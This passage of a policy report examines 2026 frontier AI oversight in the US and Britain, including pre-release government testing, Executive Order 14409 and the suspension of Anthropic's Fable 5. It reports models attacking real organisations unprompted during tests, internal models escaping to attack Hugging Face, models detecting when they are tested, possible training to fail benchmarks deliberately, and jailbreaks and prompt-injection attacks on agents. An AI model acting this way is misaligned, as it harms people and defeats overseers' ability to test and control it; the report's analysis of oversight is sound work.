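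The three-year block in the Great American AI Act would cover most of the period in which Woodside and others expect RSI. Its effect on safety therefore depends on what the federal framework contains. If it included powers like those in AB 1, preemption might cost little, but a framework limited to publishing information would leave nobody able to order a halt under it. In early December the status of the various measures was:

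| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in 2026; agencies are putting them into effect |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Law; take effect in January 2027 |
| Shutdown power and RSI cap (California) | Recommended in November 2026; not law |
| AB 1, SB 27 and SB 11 (California) | Introduced in December 2026 |
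| SAFE AI Act and revised FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed; not law |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft; not introduced |

### Whether the veto was a mistake

In 2024 there was a reasonable case for waiting. No public model could find serious software flaws unaided, and few people outside the companies knew how to audit a frontier model. The delay also led to a law that faced much less opposition and that New York and Illinois could build on. If SB 1047 had become law and worked poorly, legislators elsewhere might have been more reluctant to act.

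But much of what Newsom now recommends was in SB 1047, the bill he rejected, including independent checks and a working shutdown mechanism. If he had signed it, auditors would have had about six months' experience by the time of the Hugging Face attack. Developers would probably have had to report such incidents within 72 hours, because the bill's definition of an incident did not require anyone to have been hurt.

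It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the incidents. The bill required its most demanding assessment before a developer used a model for something other than training or evaluation, and these models were under evaluation. The duties that applied before training would have helped only if they had led companies to isolate their tests better, and a written protocol can miss an error like a misconfigured connection.

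The clearest harm from the veto was delay. Newsom asked for better evidence without naming any finding that would lead him to accept stronger rules, so the state had no law ready when the evidence came. Two months passed between the July attack and his order, and another two before the report appeared. When legislators introduced their bills in December, SB 53 still gave California no power to order a developer to stop.

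## Voluntary government testing before release in the United States and Britain

State laws such as SB 53 mostly require developers to send documents to officials. The American and British governments have tried to learn more by testing frontier models themselves, usually in the last weeks before release. In both countries this testing depends on the developers' consent.

### From the 2023 pledges to written agreements

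In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised President Biden they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about the risks with governments. The companies also agreed to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. There were no penalties for breaking the pledges, and a company could keep them without showing a government an unreleased model.

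That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to do this testing. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce and took the name AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. Neither institute could require developers to hand over a model, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the large developers had still not given the British institute early access.

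In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to their major new models before release, as Feiner reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*. The two institutes published their first joint evaluation that November, according to the timeline in EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. It covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried known tricks for getting past its safeguards, and most of the tricks worked.

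The agreements, as announced, set no minimum time for testing. The institutes described their time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as limited and warned that longer tests might have found more. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some recent models, compared with several months for earlier ones.

Government testing sometimes changed a product. In July 2025 OpenAI gave the American testers early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that could use a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. They learned how it worked, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. They combined these with a method of tricking the agent into following an outsider's instructions, which let them take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack succeeded about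 half the time. OpenAI published this account that September and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

British testers also examined ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them details of unreleased safeguards and versions of the models with some protections switched off. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its filters. These cases show that government testers can find faults a capable developer has missed. But early access to ChatGPT Agent mainly helped them prepare, because they found its two flaws only after customers had the product.

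### How Mythos Preview changed the White House's position

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Despite the new name, the centre continued to test models for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

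Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 made this hands-off policy harder to defend. A private company had decided by itself which organisations would get help repairing serious software flaws, and had not needed the government's agreement.

The White House changed course within a month. By 5 May it was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It had already described its early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block them. The White House was also preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models even though the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Telling agencies to avoid Anthropic would have made it hard to ask the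 company for its best model.

On the same day, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

On 21 May, Trump declined to sign a draft order and postponed the ceremony because he feared the order could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

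### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order's full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns cyber defence. For example, it creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

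Section 3 deals with new models and gave officials 60 days to set up a system with the following steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
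3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a trusted partner or specify what happens if the government's tests go badly. Officials could ask the developer to wait or strengthen its safeguards, but Section 3 does not empower them to require either. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing models since 2024, although it requires the officials in charge to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST.

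That consultation was one of two notable changes from the May draft, and the other was the length of access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The case for a 90-day review is that repairs take time. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Thirty days is probably enough time to establish that a model can find serious flaws, but not to fix many of them. However, the trusted partners can continue the repairs during the limited release, so defenders may get more than 30 days in total.

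The main argument for a shorter review is competition. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimate, a 90-day delay could erase the American lead in released models. It would shrink the research lead less, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than the public release that many accounts count from. Mythos Preview reached its first outside companies around 7 April, so a full 30-day review under the order would have started around 8 March. Officials would have had the model a month before Apple or Microsoft, but 12 days after Anthropic's staff received it on 24 February.

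Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it doesn't restrict officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models that were already on the market. A later clause also prevents anyone from relying on the order to sue the government, even if officials ignore the limit in Section 3.

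### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day and told them it would stay private. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

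Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. That scope sounds broader than the order's, which bases the designation on hacking ability alone. The framework would probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

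During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. It is unclear whether these are the developer's employees, the government's or both. The order calls for protection against "insider risk" when the government has access, which suggests the limits apply to government staff. If they also cover the developer's staff, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month.

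Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. This makes the results more relevant, since later training or new safeguards could change how a model behaves. But it also means the government first sees the model near the end of the process, when the developer has less time to make changes.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models have attracted a surge of interest, including from Chinese developers, but do not yet match the best closed American ones. Officials told the companies they were considering adding open models later, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

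There is a reasonable argument for exempting open models. If they trail the frontier by several months, officials will usually see a dangerous ability first in a closed model and can warn defenders before an open one catches up. Chinese developers would also be unlikely to volunteer for an American review, so including open models might burden only their American competitors. But testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights afterwards, so the exemption makes sense only while open models stay behind. A rule that covered any open model above the NSA's threshold would impose little burden until one reached it.

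In September more than two dozen organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The coalition's letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that more public debate would help the government keep its lead over China. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed uncertainties about which models it covers and who has access to it.

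A White House official defended the decision by saying that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. A stronger reason to keep the benchmarks secret is that developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and so escape designation, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry American officials. But that reasoning does not apply to the procedure, because publishing who makes the decision, how long the review lasts and how a company can object would not help anyone build a weapon.

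### The independence of the American centre

The framework assigns the review to officials from several parts of the administration. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a continuing struggle among them for control of model testing, although CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role.

The centre was in a weak position to compete. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director, then pushed him out after four days. A department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his appointment, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

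In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the centre had not resumed publishing them by early November.

The centre took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn, after Trump ordered the government on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. Its main functions stayed the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still describes it as industry's main contact in the government, with the task of making voluntary agreements with developers.

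On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity, reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

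Both effects are possible, and the second could be valuable to a centre with so little money. But the new arrangement is worrying because the centre no longer publishes its results. When it did, a company or an outside researcher could dispute them, and a change made for political reasons might have come to light. Now the public cannot tell whether the centre found nothing, found something and was overruled, or never received the model. Transformer supports writing the centre into law. A law could require it to publish at least a summary of each test and make its director harder to remove.

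### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much administrative machinery it creates. Critics on the left and the right have objected more strongly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

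Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, makes this argument most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. Officials set the standards, influence who gets early access and in effect decide when the public can have a model. After the June suspension, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and Conner thinks it did so with Anthropic's experience in mind.

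The government's role in choosing partners supports him. In July CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the lists of organisations with access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives described a looser process in which the company sends the government a list of customers and gets feedback. They said they could not explain how the White House decides.

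A White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for ..." and that companies take part voluntarily. This describes the order accurately, since a developer that ignored the framework would not break any rule in it. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* warned in June that companies in a hurry could opt out.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by hightechir, explains how incentives could lead developers to cooperate without a legal requirement. A developer can learn whether its model is covered only by talking to the government, because the benchmark is classified. The government also helps to choose the partners, which makes cooperation a commercial advantage. The same newsletter also considers the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to use it.

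Britain's institute is much richer than CAISSI, but its government has less power over American companies, and the institute could not require them to submit models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The companies may have made this choice freely, but the American framework may also have discouraged them, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

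So the American system works much like a licence for the few companies that make the most capable closed models and depend on the government's goodwill. For everyone else it is voluntary or does not apply. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, but even the leading companies lack some of these protections. Conner wants Congress to supply them. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted as this one did in June, but he wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

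He also describes how a president could abuse the present system. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold up one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner's think tank often opposes the administration. But nothing in the published order would prevent either, and the public would struggle to find out.

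Critics also complain that the framework favours large companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about not being informed, and the coalition that wrote to the White House feared that secrecy could entrench the most powerful laboratories. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, while most small and open-source companies did not see it. The direct burden falls on the leading developers, since only they face a delay of up to 30 days. Their access to the draft will matter more if the government later extends the rules to smaller companies, because the large companies will have helped to write them.

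### What a 30-day cyber review can and cannot find

Hacking is one of the easier dangerous abilities to measure. Testers can check whether a model finds a flaw in a copy of a real program, or how far it breaks into a practice network. The result is usually clear, and a month is long enough to repeat the test many times with different tools. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of how foreign spies operate, which developers lack. In a review, they could therefore have recognised Mythos Preview's main danger without relying on Anthropic's description.

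The score measures what a model can do when testers ask it to hack, but gives much less information about what the model will do unasked. In August 2026 the British institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Two models with the same hacking score could differ greatly in how likely they are to attack people or organizations unasked. The incident also shows that a government test can cause harm if the testers do not isolate the model properly.

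Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch in a short review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks an outside system without permission once in every 10,000 tasks. If government testers run 5,000 tasks, the chance that they see at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.39

Testers would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such attack. If the developer's own staff had meanwhile given the model 100,000 tasks a day for six weeks, it would have made about 420 such attacks inside the company. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If it can detect when it is being tested, as some recent models increasingly can, testers are less likely to see an attack.

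A cyber review also does not directly assess other dangers. CAISSI's separate agreements with developers allow tests for biological and chemical risks, but the order covers a model only because of its hacking ability. A specialised biology model that could help to design a pathogen would not reach the NSA's threshold, however dangerous it was. The order also does not call for measuring how much AI research a model can automate, although the leading developers' own frameworks do. In September the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing tests and of how the United States governs new risks.

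The most important gap is internal use. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a model that the developer never plans to release may never be reviewed. Even if a model is meant for release, the review can begin weeks after staff start using it. The review would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still in internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

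Officials could narrow this gap without a new order. The second step in Section 3 already lets a developer ask about a model "under development", so the government could invite companies to ask when a training run ends or before staff get general access. CAISI could then test an early version for a few days and the finished one for longer. In August the administration asked companies for nearly finished models instead.

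## The order to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after release

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release, although government testers had examined it beforehand. Anthropic had released one version, Claude Fable 5, to the general public and another with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing.

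Fable 5's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each conversation. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anyone who found a way round the classifiers (a jailbreak) might be able to use some of Mythos 5's hacking ability.

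### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told the company. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

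Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the company got a call at about 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down because of an unexplained national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from using either version without a licence. By about 10 p.m. both versions were offline for everyone.

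Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. An American official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after nearly 19 days offline, though Mythos 5's foreign partners were still waiting for access.

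### How a rule about nationality reached everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

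American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. The government seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei realised the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

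A rule based on nationality was poorly suited to the danger the government described, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Mythos 5 did not have the hacking safeguards that the jailbreak bypassed, so the jailbreak cannot explain why the order covered that model. Officials' separate worry about Chinese access, described below, is a better explanation.

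Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers but never the weights or the code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that a foreign rival might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a process called distillation. The essay finds that argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the original code.

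Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible, because model answers that help people build tools for cyberattacks might themselves be controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

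The R Street Institute objected on more practical grounds that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good argument against controlling published weights, but Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Those computers were an effective chokepoint, and the model was offline within five hours after the letter arrived.

### What officials had seen before the release

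Officials had plenty of contact with Anthropic before 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But Anthropic disclosed on the day of the launch that the British institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic also warned that no safeguard was likely to stop every jailbreak.

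The Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable 5 without finding significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic itself claimed it had explicit approval.

Other officials gave a different account. According to Lawfare, one told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release and that Anthropic had declined. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

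These accounts can all be true if different parts of the government wanted different things. Commerce's testers could have been satisfied while the NSA was alarmed, and Anthropic could have taken one office's approval for the whole government's. The two sides were in contact early, but they did not reach a decision that both accepted as final.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That criticism seems unfair with regard to the order's review procedure. A full 30-day review before 9 June would have had to start on 10 May, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order, and the framework for such reviews was not ready until August. Anthropic could have waited for the framework voluntarily, but it would have had to hold back a finished model for about two months, plus the review time.

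### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. IAPP reports that another official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging.

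Anthropic denied refusing to resolve the issue. It called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic argued that recalling models for jailbreaks like this would in effect stop all frontier releases.

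Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had used the model as an ordinary defender would. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

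The government could make a stronger argument than the one Sacks offered. A small flaw in a model's safeguards can be the first sign of a larger one, and the British testers had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. If the safeguards failed completely, very many people would have had a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Officials had less than a day between Jassy's call and their ultimatum, and they could reverse a suspension later. On this view, they could justify the suspension by showing that they could not yet rule out a serious jailbreak.

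But nobody can rule out a serious jailbreak for any current model, so this argument needs a limit. The best available limit is whether the jailbreak gives people abilities they cannot already get elsewhere. Anthropic published detailed results on that question, while the government issued its order without publishing any evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

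CAISI's opinion does not settle the matter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI reportedly rejected the company's first fixes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were better than any other model's but not good enough for a model this capable.

### The quarrels behind the order

By the time Fable 5 came out, the administration distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Several weeks earlier, officials had approved 111 organisations for access. Anthropic then told them that about 50 more also had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Officials then threatened export controls for the first time. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Some reports named the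 company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

Preventing Chinese access was a more natural use for export controls than responding to a jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* notes that China could have tried to copy the model through distillation. But a letter naming the suspect company, or certain countries, would have dealt with that danger without barring Britain and Japan.

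In an earlier dispute, in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's supporters argued that elected governments control military policy and a private company should not set limits on it. But Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general quoted by PBS, called the company's limits "reasonable" and thought such models were not ready for national security work.

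In February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. No American business had received that label before. Anthropic went to court, and by mid-April Trump's order to the agencies was on hold during the litigation, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's designation in federal court when the Fable order arrived in June.

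Some observers therefore saw the Fable order as revenge. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A White House official said the two disputes were completely unrelated. Bessent's role also counts against the revenge theory, because he had helped to repair relations with Anthropic in the spring and was the first senior official to act on Amazon's warning. The evidence supports, at most, the weaker claim that the quarrels left each side less willing to believe the other on 12 June.

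### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government soon asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had vetted, and OpenAI did so, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That limited release began on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back. On 3 July the wider release was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government. OpenAI did not know what Anthropic and the White House had discussed, so it could not learn from Anthropic's experience which safeguards would satisfy officials.

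OpenAI's case weakens the claim that the administration would restrain only Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received a letter threatening criminal penalties. It also shows the advantage of acting before a general release. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model but did not lose one they were already using, and officials did not have to rely on a strained reading of export law. Acting earlier did not make the government's standards clearer.

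### Who bore the costs

The direct harm to most customers was probably modest. They had used Fable 5 for less than four days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models still worked. An order three months later would have been far more disruptive. But businesses learned that a model could disappear in one evening for reasons nobody would explain, which makes it riskier to build anything important on a new model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality.

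Defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 was the strongest tool for finding software flaws before attackers do. American organisations on Lutnick's list were without it for two weeks. Those that could go back to Mythos Preview lost less. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

The order hurt allied countries most. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden withdrawal had set back their cyber capabilities, and the first restoration of access excluded them. European officials were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. As written, the order applied even to the British institute that had helped test the safeguards, and to foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the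 problem.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government gained promises of earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its own tests. Most of these benefits did not require a worldwide shutdown. The order was out of proportion to the danger unless the government had evidence of a much more serious jailbreak than the one Anthropic reviewed.

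### A procedure that might have avoided the shutdown

On 12 June the two sides had no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what other available tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
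- How easily can other people find it?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two but might score higher on the third, because Anthropic itself called the method relatively simple. With a scale like this, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have disagreed, because each would have filled in its own scores. Somebody independent has to do the scoring, and CAISI was the obvious candidate because it had the technical staff and an existing agreement with Anthropic.

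The procedure would also need steps between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. Fable 5 already had a suitable one. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it was unsure which were dangerous. It could have agreed beforehand to do the same with all programming-security questions for a few days while CAISI checked a reported jailbreak. Most customers would have noticed little. This might not have worked if the jailbreak could also hide a request's subject from the broader filter. In that case, briefly suspending Fable 5 would have been a reasonable next step.

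Amazon, Anthropic and the government would also have needed to know whom to contact. Jassy warned the Treasury, Commerce issued the order, and the national cyber director, the NSA and the White House science office joined the talks that followed. If Amazon had sent its report to CAISI and Anthropic at the same time, testers could have started work before cabinet members took positions.

Anthropic would also have had to promise to restrict a model temporarily whenever CAISI asked, and to contest the request only afterwards. Even if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, a company cannot expect officials to rely on its word when its own product is at stake. The promise would have given officials little reason to use export controls. In exchange, the government would have had to give its reasons in writing, set a deadline for its tests and state the conditions for lifting the restriction.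 Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for criteria of this kind in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June.

This procedure would probably have prevented the shutdown if the jailbreak was the real cause. It would not have resolved the argument over Chinese access. For that, the two sides needed a simpler agreement that no organisation would get Mythos until officials had cleared it. The procedure also could not bind an administration that wanted to punish a company, because only a law that courts can enforce would do that. Days before the order, Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, but he also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

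The administration has shown less interest in a law. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed developers to the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 and said they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

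## Agreements between states before or at a danger threshold

The US government got Claude Fable 5 taken offline in an evening, but an American order can't stop a Chinese developer from training an equally capable model. Preventing that requires states to coordinate. They could keep building until an intelligence explosion is about to begin and then stop briefly to negotiate, or they could agree on limits now, before anyone can build a system dangerous enough to need them.

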